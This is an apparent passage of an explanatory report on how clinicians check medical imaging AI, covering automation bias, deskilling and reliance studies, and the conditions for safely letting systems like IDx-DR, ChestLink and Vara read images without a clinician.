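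According to Jones and colleagues, referral can still work well for models that were equally accurate for every group before any referrals. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) reports that they trained such models with GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst-performing group. Yang and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments suggest that a hospital would have to check that a model is equally accurate across groups of its own patients, because fairness at one hospital often did not carry over to another.

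Referral can also inconvenience some groups more than others. In Tamil Nadu, Google's eye-screening system rejected photographs of patients over 60 more often than average, so older people were more likely to have to see a specialist just because their photographs had been rejected.

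## Experiments on clinicians as the check on the model

Software often fails to flag its own errors, so most approved systems rely on a clinician to catch them. The clinician usually works with the model's answer on the screen, which can make errors harder to catch because of automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system.

### Wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

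| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly mattered when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. However, the radiologists never rated these mammograms without a suggestion, so some of the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate anyway.

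*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports an experiment with 69 physicians. They were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, even when they saw no AI prediction. Showing them the wrong prediction left their accuracy about the same. The difficulty of the cases seems to have mattered more than the bad advice in that experiment.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* separates the two effects better, because nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times. With only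 three readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experience protects against false marks, but it shows that the marks themselves can mislead readers.

A false mark from the AI leads to an unnecessary examination, but a missing mark can leave a cancer untreated. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time. A model that reports an unfamiliar disease as "no disease" could likewise lead radiologists to give the image less attention and miss the disease.

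Laboratory figures like these may not match what happens in a clinic. Readers may be less careful in an experiment because their mistakes harm nobody. They may also expect more disease. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, treat this expectation as a possible source of bias. Half of the women in their reader study had cancer, while screening finds it in fewer than one woman in 100.

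### Combining two opinions

A hospital could accept some automation bias if AI made its radiologists more accurate overall. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays and found no improvement on average, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analysed their data. Both papers report "automation neglect", meaning that people give the AI's prediction too little weight when combining it with their own information.

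Suppose a radiologist reads a film and estimates a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. A program then reports disease, which should multiply the odds by 9. The new odds are 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. If she gives the program's evidence half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by only 3, the square root of 9, and arrives at 43%. In practice, the correct factor may be smaller than 9, because both readings come from the same film and may be based on the same shadow.

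The same radiologist can show both automation neglect and automation bias, giving too little weight to the program's many good predictions and too much to a few bad ones. To benefit from the program, she needs to know which predictions to trust.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the same experiment to examine which radiologists benefit from AI assistance. The 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Most read 30 cases with AI and 30 different cases without it. The researchers measured error as the distance between each estimate and a reference probability, on a scale of 0 to 100. AI reduced average error by 1.4 points for the radiologist it helped most and increased it by 1.3 points for the one it harmed most. Without AI, the radiologists'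 average errors ranged from 6 to 14 points.

Radiologists' skill, years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit from AI. When Yu, Moehring and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, they found a strong but false correlation between lower skill and greater benefit, because a radiologist who does badly on some cases by chance will probably do better the next time, with or without AI. The correlation was no longer significant when they measured skill and benefit on separate cases.

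The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more. Predictions within 20 points of the reference reduced radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points, while those more than 80 points off increased it by 16.8. Errors that large had little effect on the overall average because they occurred in only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in which the AI was within 20 points. They could be far more common at a hospital where many images are unfamiliar to the model.

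These extreme errors all appear to have been overestimates, since the published breakdown shows no prediction more than 80 points too low. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on how radiologists respond when a program rates an obvious disease as very unlikely. Moderate underestimates were associated with better readings, but the researchers warn against using this pattern to draw conclusions about how radiologists think.

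Some studies do report an average gain. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists scored 597 on 50 films without AI and 619 on another 50 with it, and read the second set in 41% less time. But everyone read without AI first, so practice or an easier second set could explain both improvements.

A clinician using a good model can also perform worse than the model alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The size of the difference may not carry over from written cases to images, but the physicians evidently failed to use much of what the model could offer.

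### How reliance changes with use

Experiments usually last a few hours, but clinicians' habits may take months to form. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results at first and 12% by the second year.

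The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. The rejection rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. If 20% of the positive results were false, for example, radiologists who rejected only 12% would be accepting at least 8 false alarms in every 100 positive results. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results, while others rejected almost none. Patient mortality did not change, but a small number of missed clots would hardly affect it.

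### Explanations, training and reading order

Developers often add explanations to help clinicians decide when to trust a model. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* describes the common expectations that radiologists who see a model's reasoning will judge its advice better and follow it more often. Following the advice more often is an improvement only if the advice is good.

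In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with help from AI. Those who also received explanations had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who did not. Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms.

Other studies measure trust instead of accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. Greater trust would be harmful at a hospital where the model was failing.

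The form of an explanation affects which errors a clinician can see. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared three forms for software that estimates how far a cancer has spread. The first let radiologists check individual lesions, which exposed local errors but not faults in how the software combined the lesions into a stage. Radiologists trusted the second most because it resembled their own reasoning, but it demanded more mental effort. The third was so abstract that it often undermined their trust. These findings come largely from interviews, so they are better evidence of what radiologists thought of the explanations than of how many errors they caught.

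Warning clinicians about AI errors may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Training may still reduce the effect, but establishing that would require a comparison with untrained physicians. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test any of these measures.

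Another option is to have clinicians record their own opinion before they see the model's. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends this order, but as part of an untested framework. In the PRAIM screening study, radiologists saw the model's alerts only after recording their own opinion, but they saw its "normal" tags beforehand, so the tags could influence how carefully they looked. Reading first takes as long as working without AI, so a hospital that adopts this order loses much of the time it hoped to save.

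### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. This would make them a weaker check on the model, because they need their own skill most when the model fails. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

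*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days but not others. The study compared 795 procedures from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 procedures done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

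Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. The rate in procedures with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though chance could explain that difference. Tired doctors, a different mix of patients, or a loss of skill that the software only partly offset could have lowered both rates.

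*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a convenient substitute for the adenoma detection rate.

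| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a moderate loss remains possible. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the researchers adjusted for which doctors performed the procedures, almost none of that gain remained once the AI was removed. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

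The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), a retrospective study of six doctors by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, reports that those who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies.

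Budzyń and colleagues have since called their study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the task when software reliably does one part. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. These precautions are sensible even if the Polish result is wrong, because without them a hospital will not know how well its doctors can work when the software fails.

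### Clinicians and models on the same unfamiliar cases

Whether clinicians handle unfamiliar inputs better than models depends on what makes the inputs unfamiliar. After the mammography upgrade in Grampian, the human readers' results held steady while the AI program's recalls rose sharply. Datta and colleagues found that radiologists did far better than the general-purpose models of 2025 on difficult diagnoses. In the mock radiology examinations, nearly all the radiologists recognised the Paget's disease that the software missed.

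But radiologists already knew these diseases from training or practice, while the models may have been trained on few or no examples of them. The last two tests are therefore the right comparison for a hospital choosing between radiologists and models today, though they provide little evidence on how either would handle a disease that is new to both.

No experiments appear to have tested how well radiologists catch a model's errors on unfamiliar cases after seeing its answer. Researchers would need to show radiologists familiar and unfamiliar cases, with and without the model's answer, and give the model the same clinical information as the radiologists. The Grampian readers and the radiologists in the mock examinations never saw the AI program's output. Their success shows that people can correctly read images on which a model fails, but not that they would still do so after seeing that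 the model had classified the image as normal.

### When review adds safety and when it moves the blame

Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and a program detects 900 of them. If a reader would find 71% of the other 100 on her own, the two together could find 971. This calculation assumes that the cancers the program misses are no harder than average for her to detect, and that its output does not influence her. If the program's failure to flag these cancers reduces her sensitivity to 39%, as in the eye-tracking experiment, the total is 939. Her review still catches 39 cancers the program missed, but that is little more than half of the 71 expected.

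She can also overrule the program when it is right. If she wrongly dismisses 5% of its 900 correct detections, 45 women lose a diagnosis, more than the 39 she saves. Her review then increases the number of missed cancers, though it may still be worthwhile if it prevents many false alarms. In the LungIMPACT trial, reporters sometimes overruled correct alerts in patients with lung cancer. Sending disagreements to another reader can reduce such losses.

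Review therefore improves safety when clinicians look at the image themselves, can recognise the problem, and catch more of the model's errors than they introduce. The very experienced aneurysm readers seem to have met these conditions for false marks. Clinicians who have only a few seconds to approve a "normal" result, or who no longer practise without the software, may not meet them. No clinician can correct the model from an image that shows no visible sign of the disease.

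In those cases, the clinician's signature mostly determines who is held responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* contrasts unaided diagnosis, where an identified clinician is accountable, with AI support, which spreads accountability across developers, hospitals and users. Requiring a signature makes one person accountable again, whether or not she had a realistic chance of catching the error. A hospital can check whether its clinicians have that chance by giving them cases that the model is known to get wrong, including unusual ones, and counting how many they correct when shown the model's answer.

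## Reading without a clinician: authorised systems and the conditions for safe delegation

Regulators have authorised a few programs to issue results without a clinician viewing the image. IDx-DR looks for diabetic eye disease, ChestLink clears normal chest X-rays, and Vara's program clears normal mammograms. With no reader to catch an error, patients' safety depends on which images reach the program and how soon someone notices that it has begun to fail.

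### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to work without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph both eyes, and the program reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy, or that the photographs are too poor to use. Patients with a positive result should see an eye specialist, and those with a negative result should be tested again in a year.

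One part of the program checks focus, colour, exposure and whether the photographs show the right area of the retina. This takes seconds, so staff can retake a bad picture while the patient is still in the chair. Separate detectors then look for known signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and a final step combines their outputs. This design is probably less prone to shortcuts than a single network trained only on diagnoses. It can still make errors, such as mistaking a shiny membrane in a young person's retina for fatty deposits.

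In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system they tested. The staff who ran the system had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, more detailed images of the same patients with another camera, and a specialist reading centre graded those images to provide the reference standard.

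Among the 819 patients with both results, the program detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After an adjustment for how the trial recruited patients, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Both exceeded the trial's goals of 85% and 82.5%, although the confidence interval for sensitivity extended below the goal, to 81.8%. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter reference standard, less expert photography and less selective recruitment.

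About one in 23 of the people the program cleared therefore had disease that needed attention. That is a high rate for a test with no second reader, but the missed disease was mostly moderate. The program caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form, and a patient who returns a year later has another chance of having the disease detected. The alternative is direct examination by an ophthalmologist, which found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases in earlier studies that used the same grading scale.

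The program rejected the photographs of 33 patients, 10 of whom had more than mild disease. If all 33 see a specialist, 183 of the 208 patients with more than mild disease get a referral, or 88%. If the 33 go home instead, 173 do, or 83%. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's instructions for practices to retest or refer such patients immediately.

Rejections can be far more common than in the trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Only 63.4% received a result, compared with 96.1% in the American trial. The program rejected the images of 26.1%, and staff could not obtain images for another 10.5%. The American staff had retaken rejected photographs and used drops to widen the pupils of about a quarter of patients, but the German study allowed neither. Practice also reduced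 rejections. A medical student's rejection rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

Patients with serious disease were more likely to leave without a result. Staff could not photograph 37% of the patients who had severe retinopathy in the left eye. Among patients the program graded, the grade was too mild for 4.8% and too severe for 41.0%, so its most common error was to send people to a specialist unnecessarily.

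The FDA limited IDx-DR to adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the maker ran at eight primary care sites when it paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera. The mammography program in Grampian, by contrast, received images from upgraded machines before anyone had tested it on such images.

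IDx-DR also looks for only one disease. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program gave six of them a negative result. The FDA requires a warning that patients should not rely on the program to detect any other eye disease. Other companies have since sought authorisation for their own systems. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of one competitor, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

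### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

Oxipit's ChestLink received European approval (the CE mark) in March 2022. It sorts chest X-rays into "high-confidence normal" and everything else, writes the reports for the first group, and leaves the rest to radiologists.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested the system on 1,529 X-rays from four Danish hospitals and compared its answers with those of specialist chest radiologists. It withheld clearance from 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and from 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. The 72.3% may understate what the hospitals' radiologists saw, because they may have left harmless abnormalities out of their reports.

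The software achieved this sensitivity by clearing few films. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal films, or 7.8% of the whole workload. According to AuntMinnie, the share was 11.6% among outpatients, more of whom are healthy. Oxipit had predicted that ChestLink would automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting (Fischer, 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*).

ChestLink also cleared 10 abnormal films, so 7.7% of its 130 "normal" reports were wrong, and one of those patients had a critical finding. Plesner said his group had found no major mistake, so he presumably did not think the missed finding was dangerous. Still, a patient with a clear report needs to know how often clear reports are wrong, which the 99.1% sensitivity figure does not measure.

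The Danish films date from January 2020, before COVID-19 reached Denmark, so the test could not show how ChestLink would have handled a new lung disease that appeared a few weeks later. Oxipit offered evidence from a longer period, reporting that the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites without a clinically relevant error, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. But the company could count only the errors someone found. Plesner and colleagues proposed a larger trial in which radiologists would still review every film the software cleared.

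### Vara and clearly normal mammograms

In September 2026, Vara announced a CE mark for what it calls autonomous triage. Its software can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads every mammogram that it does not clear. The approval covers organised screening programmes and excludes women with symptoms. Vara estimates that 97% of screening mammograms are normal. It does not expect programmes to adopt autonomous triage immediately, because national guidelines have to permit it first.

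The company credits the approval largely to ATMON, a monitoring system that runs alongside the diagnostic model. ATMON sets a threshold for each site, which could prevent a mismatch like the one in Grampian. It then tracks the state of the computer system, changes to the mammography machines, daily performance signals, and the site's recall and cancer detection rates. If a signal moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

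Vara's announcements do not give those limits, and a problem can take months to show in the cancer detection rate. A site that screens 2,000 women a month and finds six cancers per 1,000 will expect 12 a month, but chance alone will often produce 8 or 16. If the program began to clear a quarter of the cancers as normal, the site would need about five months to distinguish the fall from chance. By then it would have expected 64 cancers and found 48, a gap of two standard deviations.

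Vara cites the PRAIM study as evidence for the certification. But The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested a different use, in which radiologists still read every mammogram. MedTech Dive adds that Vara funded the study.

PRAIM allows a rough estimate of the risk. The 45 cancers among its roughly 263,000 "normal" examinations amount to 1.7 per 10,000, and in autonomous use those women would have received an all-clear. The true rate could be higher if the tags made radiologists less careful, or lower if Vara sets a stricter threshold when no radiologist will check the results. Only a study of the autonomous mode can determine the rate.

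### The rules in force

The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR required the maker to write down in advance how large a change to the program would need a new review. Since December 2022, American law has also let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes, their risks, and the tests that each must pass. The company can then make those changes without a new application. A plan could, for example, let a company reset thresholds soon after a scanner upgrade, but it can cover only changes that the company foresees.

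The FDA has done less to settle how to measure a program's performance after release. In September 2025, it asked for public comments on methods, including how to detect drift, but the request placed no new duties on manufacturers.

In the European Union, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses devices such as ChestLink and Vara's program before they can be sold. Both are in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class. Their makers must monitor them in use, report serious incidents and update a safety report at least once a year. However, the device regulation requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and devices in the highest class. Vara has not named the notified body that assessed its program. The FDA, by contrast, has published its account of the evidence for IDx-DR.

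The EU's AI Act will require human oversight, among other duties, for AI that it classes as high-risk. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Vara presents ATMON as a way to meet the oversight duty. Its chief executive wrote as though the duty already applied, but The Next Web notes that the company's press release correctly put it in the future. Regulators will have to decide whether monitoring a site's statistics counts as human oversight when no person sees the individual images.

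### How many unfamiliar cases a service can tolerate

Suppose a clinician misjudges 1% of all cases. A program misjudges 0.5% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases, the program's overall error rate is

0.005(1 − *u*) + 0.30*u* = 0.005 + 0.295*u*

The program's error rate equals the clinician's 1% when *u* = 0.005/0.295, or 1.7%. The program makes fewer errors than the clinician below that share and more above it.

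A detector that recognises 70% of the unfamiliar cases and refers them to the clinician lowers the error rate on unfamiliar cases to 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 1% = 9.7%. The break-even share rises to 0.005/0.092, or 5.4%. If the detector also refers 5% of familiar cases by mistake, the break-even share is 5.2%. Even an imperfect detector can thus triple the share of unfamiliar cases that a service can tolerate. But detectors tend to recognise unfamiliar equipment better than unfamiliar disease, so 70% may be too optimistic for the cases that matter most.

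At the break-even point, the program's errors also fall on different patients than the clinician's. If 170 of 10,000 patients (1.7%) are unfamiliar cases, the clinician and the program each make about 100 errors, but about 51 of the program's are on those 170 patients. The clinician would make about two errors in that group if her 1% error rate holds for unfamiliar cases too. Delegation would then make most patients slightly safer and put the unusual ones in much greater danger.

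The share of unfamiliar cases can also change suddenly. If a new scanner or a new disease raised it to 10%, the same program without a detector would make 345 errors per 10,000 patients instead of 100. A detector would have to refer roughly 85% of the unfamiliar cases to bring errors back to the clinician's level.

### How long it takes to show that misses are rare

A hospital may want to show that fewer than one cleared patient in 10,000 has a serious disease. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* cleared patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small *p*

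*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To bring *p* down to one in 10,000, the hospital needs 30,000 cleared patients without a single miss, which takes 2.5 years at a site that clears 12,000 a year. The hospital also has to learn what happened to each patient, which in breast screening means waiting another two or three years for interval cancers to appear.

One miss raises the requirement to about 47,000 patients, or four years. Even a program with a true rate of one miss in 20,000, half the target rate, would have a 78% chance of at least one miss in 30,000 patients. If radiologists reread only a random tenth of the cleared images, they would need 25 years to review 30,000.

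Many programs and scanners change within these periods, and a major update to either weakens the earlier evidence. Sites can pool their results, and 25 sites of this size would reach 30,000 patients in about five weeks. But the pooled rate would be a poor guide to the rate at any one site, so a hospital that joins late still has to check that its patients and machines resemble those at the other sites.

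The Danish test of ChestLink was a respectable study, but it falls far short of such a standard. The software missed one critical finding among 130 cleared films. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6%, or 360 in 10,000.

### Conditions for safe delegation

The break-even calculation explains why a program's task should be limited to particular patients, equipment and questions. Each limit keeps out some unfamiliar cases. "Is there diabetic retinopathy in these photographs from this camera?" is a much narrower question than "Is this chest X-ray normal?", because a correct "yes" to the second rules out every disease that an X-ray can show. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* tested another product, which scores ten abnormalities, and defined "normality" as 100 minus the highest of the ten scores. A film that showed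 only an eleventh abnormality could therefore be scored as perfectly normal.

The calculation also shows the value of an input check that sends unsuitable images to a clinician. IDx-DR checks photographic quality, ChestLink clears only films it classifies with high confidence, and Grand Challenge's *Vara* lists "no classification" among the program's outputs. Neither a quality check nor a confidence check dependably catches an unfamiliar disease.

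Local validation is necessary because the 0.5% in the example applies to a program at a particular site, with that site's machines and patients. A hospital can run the program silently while radiologists read every scan. If it follows up 300 cleared patients and finds no misses, it has ruled out a miss rate above 1%. This is far from establishing a rate of one in 10,000, but it is enough to expose a gross failure before anyone relies on the program. The people who set the reference standard should also agree on what they are measuring. In a Dutch diabetes service, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% by one set of grading criteria and 68% by another, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*.

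A site can change after validation, so it needs limits, set in advance, that trigger a return to human reading when a monitored signal crosses them. Tight limits cause more false alarms. If a site monitors 20 independent signals and each gives a false alarm on 1% of days, at least one will go off on about 18% of days. Radiologists would return to full reading about once a week for no reason, and managers would be tempted to loosen the limits or ignore them.

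A trigger based on images and scores cannot detect every failure, so the site also has to track outcomes. Outcomes are easier to track in breast screening, because programmes invite the same women back and cancer registries record cancers diagnosed between screens. Hospitals are less likely to find out when a patient whose chest X-ray was clear later falls ill elsewhere.

A service can return to human reading only if it still has enough readers. Suppose two radiologists used to read each of 1,000 mammograms a month, and the program now clears half of them. The radiologists' work drops from 2,000 readings to 1,000. If the service cuts its staff to match, returning to human reading doubles the work of those who remain, and women wait longer or get hurried readings. A fault in a shared software update could force many sites to return to human reading at once, when no neighbouring service has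 readers to lend. The remaining radiologists also need regular practice with ordinary normal mammograms, which they would otherwise stop seeing.

Finally, someone has to be liable for a missed disease. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "an innovative but exceptional arrangement". Liability affects safety as well as compensation, because a company that pays for misses has a financial reason to prevent them, whereas a hospital that would be blamed for them may prefer not to look for them among its cleared cases. The EU's 2024 product liability directive counts software as a product, so patients can claim against a manufacturer without proving negligence. They would still have to show that the program was defective, which is difficult if every program misses some disease.

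| Condition | IDx-DR | ChestLink | Vara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Yes: one disease, specified patients and camera | Weak: any abnormality on a chest X-ray | Yes: one disease, screening only |
| Input check | Good for poor photographs, not for other diseases | Clears only confident normals; effect on new diseases unproven | Leaves uncertain cases to radiologists; effect on rare cancers unproven |
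| Local validation | Partly replaced by the fixed camera; local photography still matters | Left to the hospital | ATMON sets a threshold for each site |
| Trigger for reversion | Rejects single cases; no automatic return of a whole site | Daily summaries for staff to check | Automatic, but with unpublished limits |
| Tracked outcomes | Possible if patients return each year | Difficult | Good where registries record interval cancers |
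| Staff able to take over | Often scarce, which is why practices use it | Yes, since radiologists still read most films | Yes at first, at risk if services cut staff |
| Clear liability | Yes, by contract | Unclear | Unclear |

IDx-DR meets the conditions best, largely because the FDA authorised it for such a narrow task. Vara's program has the most developed plan for detecting failures but no published trial of the approved use. ChestLink has the broadest task, though hospitals that use it keep most of their readers. A hospital could partly compensate for that breadth by having radiologists review a sample of the films ChestLink clears.

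### The cost of waiting

Requiring 30,000 patients to be followed up before delegation would also harm people, because many patients don't have the clinician assumed in the comparison so far, one who reads every image promptly. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, and that more than 24,000 people a year lose their sight to the disease.

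Delay changes the break-even point. If waiting for a clinician harms 2% of patients as badly as a wrong reading would, the failure rate of human reading rises from 1% to 3%. The program in the first example then does better overall as long as fewer than 8.5% of cases are unfamiliar, even without a detector.

Some evidence suggests that autonomous programs reach patients whom clinicians do not. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous program raised screening completion among young people with diabetes to 100%. In another trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, specialists could treat more patients when IDx-DR determined who needed to see them.

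Untreated tuberculosis often kills, and many of the countries where it is common have few radiologists. In 2021, the World Health Organization accepted that software could replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for the disease. The task is narrow, and a laboratory test can correct a false alarm. A missed case gets no such check, but without the software, a patient in a district with no radiologist might not get a reading at all.

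The places that gain most from delegation are often the least able to meet the conditions for it. A clinic without specialists cannot return to human reading if the program fails, and it may have no registry for finding patients whose disease was missed. It can still choose a narrow task, refer patients whose images the program rejects, and send a random sample of cleared images to remote graders, as the screening programme in Tamil Nadu did. A well-staffed European breast screening service has less reason to move quickly. Two readers already check each woman's images, so the service can run the program without acting on its results and follow the women to their next screen, giving up only the reading time it hoped to save in that period.
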